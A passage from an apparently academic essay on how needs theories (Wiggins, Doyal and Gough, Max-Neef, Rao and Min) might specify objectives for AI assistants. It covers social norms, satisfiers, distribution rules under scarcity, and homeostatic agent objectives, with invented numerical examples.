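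"Non-impaired" is harder to interpret. The woman who eats last takes exactly the part in family life that her community assigns her, so her in-laws would see no impairment, but a doctor who found her anaemic would. The definition is neutral between cultures if it uses the doctor's standard, which relies on facts about the body, but it incorporates the custom if it uses the in-laws' standard. Boss's *Needs in Political Theory* places Doyal and Gough, along with Wiggins, among the theorists for whom harm rests on social norms that vary between cultures. That seems too strong for physical health, but it is a fair reading of "appropriate" education.

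Boss also argues that theorists must describe needs very generally for them to apply to everyone without favouring one way of life. But the philosopher Kate Soper argues that the more general a list of needs is, the less it can guide policy.

### Replacing harm with quality of life

Colton's criticisms of Wiggins are mostly about logic. Suppose someone has a painful but worthwhile dental appointment tomorrow. He skips it in every future in which he is unharmed tomorrow, so by Wiggins's definition he needs to skip it. Or suppose he wakes up stranded in the desert at sunset in a T-shirt. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would each save him, but none of them appears in every future in which he survives, so by the definition he needs none of them in particular. (The sister's need to read disappeared for the same reason, because a neighbour could help instead.) The definition also fails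 for risks. A person should stay away from a bomb with a 70% chance of exploding, but in some futures he approaches it and is unharmed, so by the definition he does not need to stay away. Finally, the definition does not specify what harm is.

Colton proposes comparing a person's life with the thing and without it. She needs it if going without would make her life from now on

1. both unsatisfactory and worse, on average, for some period, and
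2. worse in total.

Under the second condition, a person can need a dentist appointment, because skipping it would make her life worse overall. Comparing two lives also means that the campfire, the clothes and the buggy can each count as needed. For risks, Colton uses expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability, so a person can need a vaccine even though she might have stayed healthy without it.

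Here is how this works for literacy, using invented numbers. Life is scored from 0 to 10 over the next ten years, and anything below 6 is unsatisfactory. Learning to read takes a year of classes, which lowers each sibling's score by one point during that year.

| | Without reading | With reading | Ten-year total without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 5 every year | 4 in the first year, then 6.5 | 50 / 62.5 |
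| Brother | 7 every year | 6 in the first year, then 7.2 | 70 / 70.8 |

The sister meets both conditions, so she needs to read. The brother would also gain a little, but his life is satisfactory without reading, so literacy is a benefit for him and not a need. If the threshold were 7.5, he would need it too, and if it were 5, neither of them would.

The definition therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Colton suggests placing it where people ordinarily say that life is "going well", which is higher than "fair" or "minimally decent". He points out that we often ask about unmet needs when we hear that friends are not quite doing well, but not when we hear that they are doing well. This is reasonable evidence about how English speakers use the word "need". But people may judge whether a life is going well by comparing it with the lives around them, in which case local expectations would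 help set the threshold. Colton treats his suggestion as optional, and his definition works with other thresholds.

He also leaves open whether a good life consists of pleasure, flourishing or something else. Norms could enter the definition more directly here than through the threshold. If obedience to one's elders is part of a good life, then a woman who eats with the men loses some quality of life by that act alone, even if nobody minds. If only health and feelings count, the custom matters only through its effects, such as her in-laws' anger, and the system would be conditioning on the norm.

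### Whether harm needs a standard of normal functioning

A developer might hope to define harm by comparing a person only with herself, without any standard of how people ought to be doing. Colton reports that Frankfurt connects harm with becoming worse off than one was. Fletcher gives a case that supports this kind of comparison. Felipe is flourishing when he contracts an illness that will leave him in moderate pain for long periods and make it harder to pursue his projects, though his life will stay above any minimal threshold. He says he needs a transplant, and he seems to be right. Comparing his life with how it was before the illness identifies this need, which a fixed minimum would miss.

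The comparison fails for people who have always been deprived. A woman who has been underfed since childhood may be no worse off next year than she is now. Frankfurt answers that someone in a stable but bad condition can still suffer harm by lacking a cure. This covers her only because her condition is "bad", and we can't show that by comparing it with her past if she was never better off. Asking her won't settle it either if she has adapted to being underfed.

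For the body, a standard of normal functioning can fill the gap. *Medical need and health need* discusses a proposal by Daniels and Sabin to use healthcare only to restore people to normal functioning. Whether the underfed woman's blood carries enough oxygen doesn't depend on what her village thinks of her. Someone still has to choose the cut-off for anaemia, but they can base much of that choice on physiology.

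Reading has no such standard, because nothing in the human body makes literacy normal, and most people who have ever lived could not read. "Normal" can then only mean usual in a particular place, so the sister would be below normal in the city, while her brother would be normal among the herders. What is usual often becomes what people expect of one another, which makes it a social norm.

So we can compare quality of life without a standard of normal functioning, since anyone can see that the sister would do better if she could read her medicine labels. But we must use some standard to decide when a life is bad enough that what it lacks counts as a need, and outside physical health that standard is likely to be partly social. Calling a harm "serious" doesn't avoid the problem. Fletcher warns that philosophers who want needs to explain our moral duties cannot define serious harm as harm we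 have moral reasons to prevent, because that would make the explanation circular. Asking raters which harms are serious would bring their norms back into the definition.

### The definitions without their norms

Removing the norm-dependent parts narrows each definition by a different amount. Frankfurt's no longer covers desires that custom has made impossible to give up, but it still covers needs such as medicine for the sick. Braybrooke's loses his four roles, and with them the reason for including education and social acceptance, but food, water and rest remain. Doyal and Gough's keeps health, basic mental competence, and intermediate needs such as clean water and physical security, but loses whatever the word "appropriate" added. Miller's has the least left, because without decency he has no definition of harm. His list of basic needs could then be justified only on biological grounds.

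Wiggins's case is less straightforward, because his clause about unacceptable acts excludes moral wrongs as well as breaches of custom. Without it, a person who could steal shoes would no longer need money for them, which may seem tolerable. It is harder to drop the clause and accommodate a remark by the philosopher Garrett Thomson, reported by Boss, that people would still need friendship even if torture could remove that need. Unless the definition excludes such methods, an AI system could "meet" a lonely person's need for friends by changing her until she no longer had it. A developer would want to remove the village's rule about who eats first but keep the rule against torture, and so would again have to decide which norms are contingent.

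The needs that the shortened definitions share are mostly physical. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, defends a class of biological needs that do not depend on anyone's goals or purposes. *Winter is coming*, a study of how laypeople think about needs, gives the example of someone in a wood-heated cottage who will probably become life-threateningly ill without more firewood. According to the study, almost all authors would accept physical integrity as a basic need. Companionship might also qualify, because Chen and colleagues linked a lack of close ties to ill-being, but only if lasting distress counts as harm in itself.

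A meal planner could use such a list to determine that the woman who eats last needs more than two rotis. In the city, the list would give an assistant a reason to read the sister her medicine labels, because the wrong dose could make her ill, but no reason to teach her to read unless her health depended on it.

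## From general needs to concrete requirements

Suppose a flood cuts off a town and an AI system has to help the families there. Its list of basic needs includes food, but the list doesn't specify whether to send rice, send money or offer people paid work. An aid agency that says "these families need relief food" has confused a need with a satisfier, which is a particular way of meeting the need. According to *Needs*, an entry for a handbook on ethics and economics, this confusion stops people from considering better alternatives. If the shops still have stock, cash may feed the families sooner, and they can buy what they normally cook.

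The entry arranges Doyal and Gough's theory as a series of levels, which look like this for the flood:

| Level | In the flooded town | Do local norms matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic criterion | Nobody suffers serious harm | Only through the definition of harm |
| Basic need | Health | Hardly |
| What any satisfier must provide | About 2,100 kilocalories a day, with enough protein and vitamins | Hardly |
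| Specific satisfier | Rice and lentils, cash, or paid work | Yes, they affect what people will eat and who may take a job |
| Preconditions | Passable roads, open shops, someone able to organise the work | Yes, they affect whose instructions people will follow |

Someone who had never visited the town could fill in the top three rows. To fill in the fourth, the system has to know whether the families eat pork and whether women there can queue with men. It would be conditioning on these norms, since they matter only because they affect who gets fed. But it can't ignore them, because a kilocalorie target doesn't specify what to cook.

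### Soper's dilemma

Kate Soper raised this problem in 1993, in a review of Doyal and Gough's book. Hardly anyone will dispute Aristotle's remark that some things are necessary for life or for a good life. But if Aristotle had gone on to list those things, he might have listed wine, leisure and political institutions for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves. The more abstract a list of needs is, the fewer people object to it and the less it guides action. Each detail that makes the list more useful may also reflect the writer's own customs.

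AI developers face both sides of the dilemma. If they write only "meet the user's basic needs", the model fills in the details from its training text, which is full of norms. If they specify the details themselves, they may include their own norms.

Doyal and Gough try to avoid relying on social norms by using intermediate needs to connect basic needs to particular goods. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough defines intermediate needs as properties that help people stay healthy and autonomous in every culture. Houses differ greatly, for example, but people everywhere need one that keeps out the weather and disease-carrying insects. Doyal and Gough leave sexual relationships off the list because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them. Their rule excludes anything that isn't universally necessary, which helps keep out even customs that nearly every society shares.

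To find these characteristics, they rely on scientific evidence about what causes health and autonomy, and on anthropologists' comparisons of different cultures. They also want the people in need to help decide how to meet their needs. In the flooded town, this would mean asking families what they can cook before ordering the rice.

This answer works well for housing but less well for company. "Keeps out mosquitoes" is specific enough to guide a builder and isn't tied to any one culture's customs. "Significant primary relationships", another item on the list, is barely more specific than the need for company, and anyone applying it has to decide which relationships are significant. Soper saw this risk but preferred Doyal and Gough's project to cultural relativism, which she thought gave people an excuse to ignore deprivation elsewhere.

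In *Thinking about Human Need*, his reply to her review, Doyal admits that authorities have often used the word "need" to justify their power, especially when they claim that only experts can identify needs and supply what meets them. But he thinks that people who reject universal needs undermine their own case. If they defend cultural pluralism because it lets people flourish, they already rely on a general idea of flourishing. A critic who simply thinks that outsiders have no right to interfere could avoid this argument. Doyal's admission about authority also applies to AI, since an assistant that chooses satisfiers for millions of people has the kind of power he describes.

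Social norms also appear in Doyal and Gough's account of autonomy, part of what Gough calls their "thin theory" of need. He says a person's autonomy depends partly on how well she understands her culture and what it expects of her. An assistant that serves this need therefore has to teach people about norms. Doyal and Gough also describe a higher level, "critical autonomy", at which she can compare her culture's rules with those of other cultures and try to change them, or in extreme cases move to another culture. An assistant that only taught her how to fit in would serve only the basic level.

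### Satisfiers that fail or do harm

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef listed nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, recreation, creation, identity and freedom. Max-Neef (2007), in *Fundamental Human Needs*, treats them as a connected system with no ranking, except that staying alive comes first. He also sorts satisfiers by what they do to people's needs:

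| Type of satisfier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Meets several needs at once | Neighbours run a workshop together and gain income, skills and company |
| Singular | Meets one need and does little for others | A package tour provides recreation |
| Inhibiting | Meets one need in a way that blocks others | Overprotective parents keep a child safe but prevent her from learning |
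| Pseudo-satisfier | Seems to meet a need, but the effect soon fades | A status symbol gives its owner a sense of identity |
| Violator | Fails to meet the need it is supposed to meet and damages others | A government censors the press to protect the public |

An AI system could easily supply pseudo-satisfiers. In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) use the term "Empathy Fog" for people's uncertainty about how much attention and effort someone put into a message that AI helped write. A widow who receives twenty warm letters of condolence may feel cared for until she starts to wonder which friends wrote their own. The companions in Kirk and colleagues' trial may be another example, since people grew attached to them without becoming less lonely.

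The classification helps because it draws attention to how a satisfier affects the whole set of needs. But it doesn't provide a way to measure those effects, and people can disagree about which type a satisfier is. A family may regard strict rules for a daughter as synergistic because the rules give her protection and identity, while an outsider calls them inhibiting. *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit* (2023) reports that people still use the model in many settings to diagnose existing arrangements and plan better ones. Groups can fill in the matrix of needs and satisfiers themselves, and groups from different cultures may fill it in very differently, so a developer can't use one completed matrix as a reference for everybody.

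Max-Neef also counts customs and norms among the satisfiers of identity. A norm can therefore help meet the need for identity itself, as well as affect which goods will meet it. This is a problem for treating norms only as circumstances.

### The linen shirt

The classic example of a good that people need because of custom is the linen shirt in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith says the shirt is not strictly necessary for life, since the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe in his day, a respectable day-labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without one, because people would have assumed that only very bad conduct could make someone so poor. Leather shoes were a necessity for both sexes in England, for men but not poor women in Scotland, where such women could go barefoot without discredit, and for neither sex in France.

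Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, uses Smith's example to argue that poverty can be absolute and relative at the same time. The labourer must be able to appear in public without shame. This requirement is absolute, because being less ashamed than his neighbours isn't enough. The goods he needs to meet it depend on where he lives. The requirement can therefore stay the same while the goods become more expensive, as they do when a country grows richer and people begin to expect better clothes.

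A system that aims at needs would treat the linen norm as a fact about eighteenth-century Europe. It would buy the labourer a linen shirt there, but not in ancient Rome. However, the need itself is about what other people think of him. A man living alone on an island needs food and warmth, but he has nobody to make him ashamed of his clothes.

### Decent living standards

This problem seems to extend to material needs, even though many of them depend on the body. In *Decent Living Standards*, Rao and Min (2018) tried to list the material conditions that people everywhere need for basic well-being. Their list includes food, cold storage, housing, a comfortable indoor temperature, clothing, water, sanitation, clean cooking fuel, health care, schooling, a phone, a television and motorised transport. They attach quantities to many of these, but expect societies to adapt the standard to local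 customs and preferences.

Later researchers have used similar lists to calculate how much energy and material decent lives would take. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy*, allow each person 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?*, estimate that supplying such a standard to 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and materials the world uses now. So a list of needs can be concrete enough to calculate with, which answers half of Soper's dilemma. Whether the lists avoid custom is a separate matter:

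| Item | What depends on the body | What depends on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Energy, protein and vitamins | Which foods are acceptable |
| Water | Enough to drink and to prevent disease | How clean people expect each other to be |
| Indoor temperature | The range in which people stay healthy | What people wear indoors |
| Floor space | Enough to limit the spread of disease | Whether a teenager should have her own room |
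| Clothing | Warmth and protection from the sun | What looks presentable, and how often to change it |
| Refrigerator | Food that hasn't spoiled | Whether shops are close enough for daily visits |
| Motorised transport | Reaching a hospital in time | How far people live from their work |
| Phone, television, laptop | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Requirements for food, drinking water, warmth and clean air while cooking are fairly well grounded, because physiology can guide the thresholds, as it does for anaemia. Requirements for electronic goods are the least well grounded. Rao and Min list a television, while Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, only two years later, allow each household a laptop. The difference may reflect the papers' purposes more than any change in how people live, but it is hard to imagine vitamin C being replaced in the same way.

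The last column combines requirements that come from institutional arrangements with requirements that come from social norms, and a value specification should keep them apart. A girl without a laptop may fail at school because her teachers set homework online, and she would fail even if nobody thought less of her. A labourer without a linen shirt suffers only because people disapprove. *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* covers both cases when it describes satisfiers as mostly relative to institutions and cultures. A developer who wants to leave out contingent norms can include the laptop without much worry, but including the shirt, the teenager's room or the standard of cleanliness could mean treating a custom as a material need.

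### Needs-aware AI

Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, propose that developers decide what AI should do based on well-defined, measurable needs rather than whatever people want at the moment. They start with the sentence "I need coffee", which makes coffee seem to be the only option, although the speaker may need sleep or something to drink. In another example, a person needs better nutrition, which carrots or cauliflower could supply. An AI system that separates the need from the satisfier, the thing used to meet it, can look for other ways to meet the need and evaluate its work by whether the need has been met.

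They also warn that whoever defines needs gains power over other people. In their medical example, a system that decides what a patient needs and how to meet those needs has much more power than one that only offers options. Doyal makes a similar point about experts.

Watkins and Human present the proposal as a call for research and leave most of the specification open. They ask what needs are, how to measure and rank them, what will satisfy them, and how to tell when they have been satisfied. They set aside existing classifications of needs, including those that would help answer these questions. In other work, they also leave open whether a system should represent needs as constants, variables or processes.

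They favour one definition that could undo the proposal, which describes needs as gaps between current achievements and desired accomplishments. On that definition, the bride who wants to lose eight kilograms has a need to lose them, unless a standard such as avoiding serious harm restricts which accomplishments count. They also say little about what a system should do when the usual local way of meeting a need is a harmful custom.

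### Treating norms as facts

Supporters of a thin account can accept most of this. They can say that a system needs to know about norms in order to choose satisfiers, but that its goal remains free of them. The idea is easier to test when written as a formula. Let

S(N, x, n) = how well option x satisfies need N, given local norms n

A system that only conditions on norms picks the option with the highest S. A system that encodes a norm maximises something like

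S(N, x, n) + λC(x)

where C(x) is how closely the option conforms to the norm and λ is a positive weight. The difference shows up when two options satisfy the need equally well. The first system is indifferent between them, while the second prefers the one that conforms.

Take a job applicant who needs an income and asks what to wear to an interview. These invented figures are her chances of an offer:

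| | Dark suit | Jeans and a clean shirt |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Japan | 30% | 10% |
| A software start-up in the United States | 20% | 25% |
| Either, if interviewers stopped caring about clothes | 25% | 25% |

A system that conditions on the norms recommends the suit in Japan and the jeans in the United States. If interviewers stopped caring about clothes, it would recommend that she wear whatever she liked, whereas a system that had learned to reward wearing a suit would still recommend one.

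The defence works here because anyone can check whether she has an income without mentioning her clothes. Dressing for the interview also does her no harm, and she can change afterwards. The main practical risk is that the system applies the wrong norm. A game studio in Tokyo may well expect jeans, and the applicant may know this when the system has information only about the country.

Suppose a hotel receptionist asks which skin-lightening cream to buy. Her manager gives the better-paid posts to women with lighter skin, and her relatives say nobody will marry her. Some of these creams contain mercury, which can damage the kidneys. Others contain hydroquinone, which can darken patches of skin if used for years.

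She needs both health and acceptance, so the system has to compare them. Suppose both can be measured on one scale, and the cream lowers her health by 3 points. If it raises her acceptance by 2 points, she is worse off, and the system should advise against it. But if her manager and relatives became more prejudiced, the acceptance it brings might be worth 4 points. She would then be 1 point better off with the cream, and the system would recommend it. The system still wouldn't treat light skin as good in itself, but its advice would follow the norm more closely the more harshly people enforced it.

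A fixed minimum for health would prevent this, but that rule for weighing needs has to come from outside the formula. A less controversial improvement is to consider more options, such as looking for a hotel that promotes staff fairly, helping her make a complaint, or suggesting make-up that washes off. The system should also count later effects. If the cream leaves dark patches, the acceptance she gained by using it may disappear, which would make the cream a pseudo-satisfier in Max-Neef's classification.

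Good advice of this kind will often be available, so the defence is stronger than the crude sum suggests. But it fails when every other option is worse for her. If a system then helps her find the least dangerous cream, it is acting on her needs, but a system that favoured light skin might do the same.

### When acceptance consists in conforming

In the interview, the suit helps cause the job offer, and the applicant could in principle get the offer without it. Sometimes, though, conforming is part of what being accepted means. In an Old Order Amish church, a member in good standing is largely someone who keeps the *Ordnung*, the congregation's rules on dress, transport and much else, so her plain dress is part of her good standing rather than a cause of it.

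If the need is good standing in her church, S(N, x, n) is almost the same thing as C(x). The system can measure whether the need is met only by how well she conforms, so conditioning on the norm and encoding it lead to the same specification. The test of imagining that nobody cares about the norm any more also fails, because her standing would not exist if the congregation dropped all its rules, whereas a job would still exist if interviewers ignored clothes.

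A defender can reply that she needs company and people who will help when she is ill, rather than good standing itself, and that her church is one satisfier among several. A researcher can check whether she has these things without asking how she dresses. This reply works in many cases. The woman who eats last may find that her in-laws would look after her just as well if she ate with the men, in which case her place in the family depended on the custom less than she feared.

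But the reply also changes what the system is trying to provide. An assistant that treated the church as a source of company might suggest a friendly walking group to a woman who was about to lose her standing in it. She would probably think it had misunderstood her. Soper's dilemma applies here again, because the general description avoids the norm by leaving out the standing she fears losing.

If the need is described as a feeling, an assistant could meet it by changing the feeling alone. Suppose Smith's labourer only needs to be free of shame. An assistant could persuade him that linen doesn't matter, and he would feel comfortable while his neighbours refused to hire him. So the need has to include how others treat him. Where they treat him well only because he conforms, a developer can still condition on the norm, but the assistant will have to keep supplying linen shirts.

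### Advice to millions of people

The formula treats n as fixed. This is reasonable for an aunt who advises one niece, but less so for an assistant that advises a large share of a city. If the assistant changes what many people do, it also changes the expectations that sustain a norm, and therefore changes n.

Suppose that 45% of the young women in the receptionist's city lighten their skin. Lightening costs each of them 2 points in money and health. Refusing costs 5 points multiplied by the share of women who lighten, because disapproval grows as refusal becomes rarer. At 45%, refusing costs 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 points, so each woman is slightly better off lightening. Now let 30% of the women follow the assistant's advice while the rest carry on as before, with 45% of them lightening:

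| | Share who lighten | Cost of lightening | Cost of refusing | Average cost per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 45% | 2 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| Assistant recommends lightening | 61.5% | 2 | 3.08 | 2.41 |
| Assistant recommends refusing | 31.5% | 2 | 1.58 | 1.71 |

If the assistant recommends lightening, it raises the penalty for refusing from 2.25 to 3.08, and its advice looks even better the next time it measures the norm. If it recommends refusing, the penalty falls below 2, and that advice also turns out to be correct. Either recommendation would be self-fulfilling, but the average woman ends up worse off than before if the assistant recommends lightening and better off if it recommends refusing.

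The figures are invented, and real people won't all follow an assistant's advice. Disapproval may also take years to fade after behaviour changes. But the example requires only a norm that depends on how many people follow it and a source of advice that reaches many people. Aunts across a city disagree, so their advice partly cancels out, while one model is likely to give similar advice to everybody in a similar position.

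A developer could have the assistant account for its own influence and maximise how well needs are met across all its users, in which case it would recommend refusing. Considering needs would also help it decide which norms to weaken, since a custom that damages people's kidneys is a better candidate than one that makes them wear suits. But the assistant would then be choosing which norms survive instead of treating them as circumstances, and this raises the difficulties about legitimate influence that Carroll and colleagues describe.

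It would also be asking some users to take a risk for others. The receptionist loses 2.25 points if she refuses and 2 if she lightens. Refusing is better for her only if enough other women get the same advice and follow it. Until then she works for the same manager, and an assistant that cares about her needs would have to tell her about that risk.

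## Thresholds, priorities and trade-offs

An assistant that asks the receptionist to take a risk for the sake of other women is weighing her needs against theirs. A list of needs provides no rule for doing this. To turn the list into something a system can optimise, developers also have to decide how much of each thing is enough, and who goes without when there isn't enough for everyone.

### Measuring a shortfall

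The gap between what a person has and the level at which her need is met is her shortfall:

shortfall = max(0, threshold − level)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla live in the flooded town and each need 2,000 kilocalories a day. Ana has 1,000, so her shortfall is 1,000. Ben has 1,500, so his is 500. Carla has 2,600, and her shortfall is 0 rather than −600, so her surplus can't cancel out anyone else's hunger when the system adds up the shortfalls.

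A system that minimises total shortfall stops sending food once everyone has 2,000 kilocalories, while one that maximises total kilocalories keeps sending more and counts another 100 for Carla the same as another 100 for Ana. But under the shortfall objective, sharing out a surplus scores no better than letting it rot. Sen worried that a focus on minimum requirements might weaken opposition to inequality in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that meeting everyone's needs may already require redistribution from rich to poor, and that what counts as enough partly depends on how well other people live.

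If the threshold depends on other people, someone can fall further below it without losing any money. If a developer sets the income threshold at half the median, and the median rises from 20,000 to 24,000, someone who earns 9,000 goes from 1,000 short to 3,000 short. Some of the increase may be real, for instance if rents have risen too. Some may reflect only what the person's neighbours now expect people to own, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

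### Dividing 600 kilocalories

Now suppose that only 600 kilocalories are left for Ana and Ben. The encyclopedia uses this case to compare ways of distributing according to need.

If the system divides the food in proportion to their shortfalls, Ana gets 400 and Ben gets 200. That leaves her 600 short and him 300 short, so she is still twice as far from an adequate diet. If it equalises the remaining shortfalls, Ana gets 550 and Ben gets 50, leaving each 450 short. If it minimises the total shortfall, it has no reason to prefer either division, because the total is 900 whenever nobody gets more than they lack, even if Ben is fully fed and Ana is left 900 short.

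These rules differ more if Ana is ill and absorbs only half of what she eats. To minimise the total shortfall, the system gives Ben his 500 first. Ana gets the remaining 100, absorbs 50 and stays 950 short. To come as close as possible to equality, the system gives Ana all 600. She absorbs 300, which leaves her 700 short and Ben 500 short, so the total shortfall is 1,200 instead of 950.

Both results are hard to accept as a general policy. A system that minimised the total every day would feed Ben and let Ana starve because she is harder to help. A strict equaliser could use all its resources on people it can barely help. It could also waste food. If a parcel arrived with 200 kilocalories of food that Ana can't eat, the equaliser would leave it unopened, because feeding Ben would widen the gap between them.

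The philosopher Roger Crisp proposes a compromise, weighted priority, which multiplies each gain by a factor based on how badly off the person was at the start. Ana's shortfall is twice Ben's, so each kilocalorie she absorbs counts double. When she absorbs only half, each kilocalorie sent to her is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as one sent to Ben, so the rule favors neither of them. With a weight slightly above 2, Ana would get everything, and with one slightly below 2, Ben would be fed first. The encyclopedia's own illustration treats a cut from 1,000 to 800 as equal to one from 500 to 400, which seems to be a slip, since it would make Ana's gains count half as much as Ben's.

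Squaring the shortfalls before adding them gives less abrupt results, because a person's priority then falls as her gap closes. The five rules leave Ana and Ben with these shortfalls:

| Rule | Both absorb everything | Ana absorbs half |
|---|---|---|
| Divide in proportion to shortfalls | 600 and 300 | 800 and 300 |
| Come as close as possible to equality | 450 and 450 | 700 and 500 |
| Minimise the total | Any split that totals 900 | 950 and 0 |
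| Count Ana's gains double | 400 and 500 | Any split without waste |
| Minimise the sum of squares | 450 and 450 | 760 and 380 |

### Headaches and kidneys

Weighted priority still allows many small needs to outweigh a grave one. Suppose kidney failure is a need of size 100, which a transplant reduces by 90, and a headache is a need of size 2, which a tablet removes. If each reduction is weighted by the need's starting size, the transplant scores 100 × 90 = 9,000 and each tablet scores 2 × 2 = 4. A system that could afford either the transplant or 2,251 tablets would buy the tablets, because their total score is 9,004.

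Crisp's solution is to add a further threshold, so that trivial needs count only if resources are left over after the system has dealt with the serious ones. He accepts that anyone who holds this view must say where the threshold falls. The problem is worse for an AI system with hundreds of millions of users than for a hospital, because there will always be more trivial needs, such as headaches, among that many people.

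Weighted priority can also treat similar people differently. If two people have the same injury, it favours the one who is cheaper to treat. Another philosopher, Nicole Hassoun, would give policies extra credit for the number of people they help. This might show respect to more people in need, but it gives the headaches even more influence. According to the encyclopedia, no interpretation of distribution according to need is uniquely defensible under scarcity.

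### Custom or justice

A developer who chooses one of these rules makes a value judgement but doesn't necessarily adopt a social norm. Someone who equalises shortfalls because she thinks it fair would have the same reason if nobody else did it, so she isn't following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The choice also isn't contingent in the way that driving on the left is, because switching from equality to the smallest total increases Ana's shortfall by 250 kilocalories when she absorbs only half of her food.

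So the need for a distribution rule doesn't show that social norms are unavoidable, but it does weaken the claim that people everywhere could accept a specification based on needs. People can agree that Ana and Ben both need food and still disagree about who should get it, and calling the distribution rule a principle of justice doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Custom can still enter through the way developers choose the rule. If they ask raters who should eat first, they can't tell from the votes which answers reflect considered views of fairness and which reflect habit. Custom can also enter through ties. When Ana and Ben both absorb everything, a system that minimises the total has no basis for choosing among the divisions that leave 900. If a language model makes the choice, it may follow a pattern in its training text, such as serving the man first. Equalising leaves much less room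 for this, which is a practical reason to use it whether or not it is the fairest rule.

### The scholars who want a library

The objection that needs-based systems are paternalistic applies to a single person as much as to a group. The philosopher James Griffin imagines scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which would meet a need by improving their health, or a library extension, which would satisfy only an informed desire. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment when they value the extension more.

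Needs theorists, including Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, reply that people can help decide what they need and how to meet it. This is a good answer to the worry that outsiders will misjudge people's needs, but a weaker answer to Griffin, because his scholars may know that they need exercise and still want the library. If their decision is final, the need has no priority over the preference. Participation can also let customs back into the assessment of needs. If the family of the woman who eats last helps decide how much food she needs, her in-laws may say that two rotis are enough.

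The shortfall function allows a better reply to Griffin's objection. If the scholars are already reasonably healthy, their shortfall in health is 0, so the equipment would meet no unmet need, and a needs theorist can give them the library. The objection then applies only to scholars below the threshold.

### Needs first, preferences afterwards

This suggests a hybrid rule. For a single user, the system would

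1. find the options that leave her with the smallest total shortfall, and
2. choose whichever of those she most prefers.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes thresholded lexicographic ordering, a version of this from earlier research by Vamplew and colleagues. An agent first brings its safety objectives up to their thresholds and only then pursues objectives that have no upper limit. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

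The hybrid doesn't remove social norms, but it limits the harm they can do. A meal planner that followed it would first make sure that four rotis were left for the woman who eats last, then follow the family's preferences about everything else, including the order in which they eat. This would satisfy someone who objects to her hunger, but not someone who thinks that waiting is itself degrading, unless the list of needs also includes respect and waiting leaves her without enough of it.

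If applied strictly, the hybrid gives needs too much priority. Suppose Ana could visit her dying sister, but the journey would leave her 50 kilocalories short that day. Under the rule, she would have to stay home, because no preference can outweigh even a tiny shortfall. Pihlakas suggests treating many safety objectives as soft constraints, whose weight is low for small deviations and rises steeply for large ones. Ana could then make the visit but not go a week without food. However, the developer would have to decide how much weight to give needs relative to preferences, which the strict ordering was meant to avoid.

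Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose Ana has a 5% chance of running out of food with one week's supply in store, 1% with two weeks' and 0.2% with three. The risk never reaches zero, so a system that minimises her expected shortfall will keep adding to the store and never act on her preferences. Someone has to set an acceptable level of risk, which is one more number the list of needs doesn't include.

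### When someone refuses

Suppose Ben has an infected wound and refuses antibiotics, though he understands that the infection could kill him. Taken literally, the hybrid ranks every outcome in which he takes the tablets above every outcome in which he doesn't. His refusal is a preference, and preferences only break ties, so the system would hide the tablets in his food if it could.

One way to prevent this is to count the need as met once Ben has the tablets and is free to take them. The encyclopedia defends a similar view when it suggests that good policy can provide ways of meeting needs and leave the final choice to the people themselves. The system would then bring the tablets, explain the risk and accept Ben's answer. But it would also count the woman who eats last as fed if she had a full plate within reach, even if fear or long habit kept her from eating. The encyclopedia gives less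 weight to choices that reflect adaptive preferences, so the system would have to judge which refusals are free, which is hard to tell from behaviour alone.

Another way is to put autonomy on the list. Drugging the soup would then create a shortfall in autonomy, but the system would weigh that against Ben's health, and a high enough risk of death could still justify drugging it. A more reliable way is to ban force and deception before the system compares any shortfalls. The ban is a moral principle from outside the list, much like the rule against torture that Wiggins's definition needed.

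Such a ban doesn't require a system to help people harm themselves. An assistant that respects the bride's freedom can still decline to write the crash diet and tell her why, and she can find one elsewhere. The hybrid is easiest to defend when it limits what the system does for her rather than giving the system a goal to pursue against her will.

### Agents with bounded objectives

Thresholds are also supposed to make AI systems safer, because a system with a target has a point at which to stop. Researchers call such objectives homeostatic, after the way the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a range. Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test them. In one, a simulated agent loses points if it has too little or too much food or drink, and extra food doesn't make up for thirst. In another, the agent can also collect gold without limit, so this world models both needs and wants.

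The shortfall function is more lenient because it doesn't penalise excess. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats a similar one-sided version as a formal planning problem and shows that its method can solve it. For food, the two-sided version better describes what people need, because a system that only avoids shortfalls has no reason to avoid overfeeding someone.

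Having the right target isn't enough to keep a language model near it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple text tasks, running each model ten times on each task. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current quantities and its reward, then chose how much to consume. Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, they often succeeded for a while, then let one run far past its target even as their reward fell.

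In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept one of two quantities within about ten units of its target, but from step 31 it began raising its consumption of the other by five units at a time, with a few interruptions. By the end it was consuming 325 units in a single step and was almost 11,000 over the target. In a separate task, each model had to balance two goals that had no upper limit but brought diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one trial with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance them helped a lot, but some failures remained.

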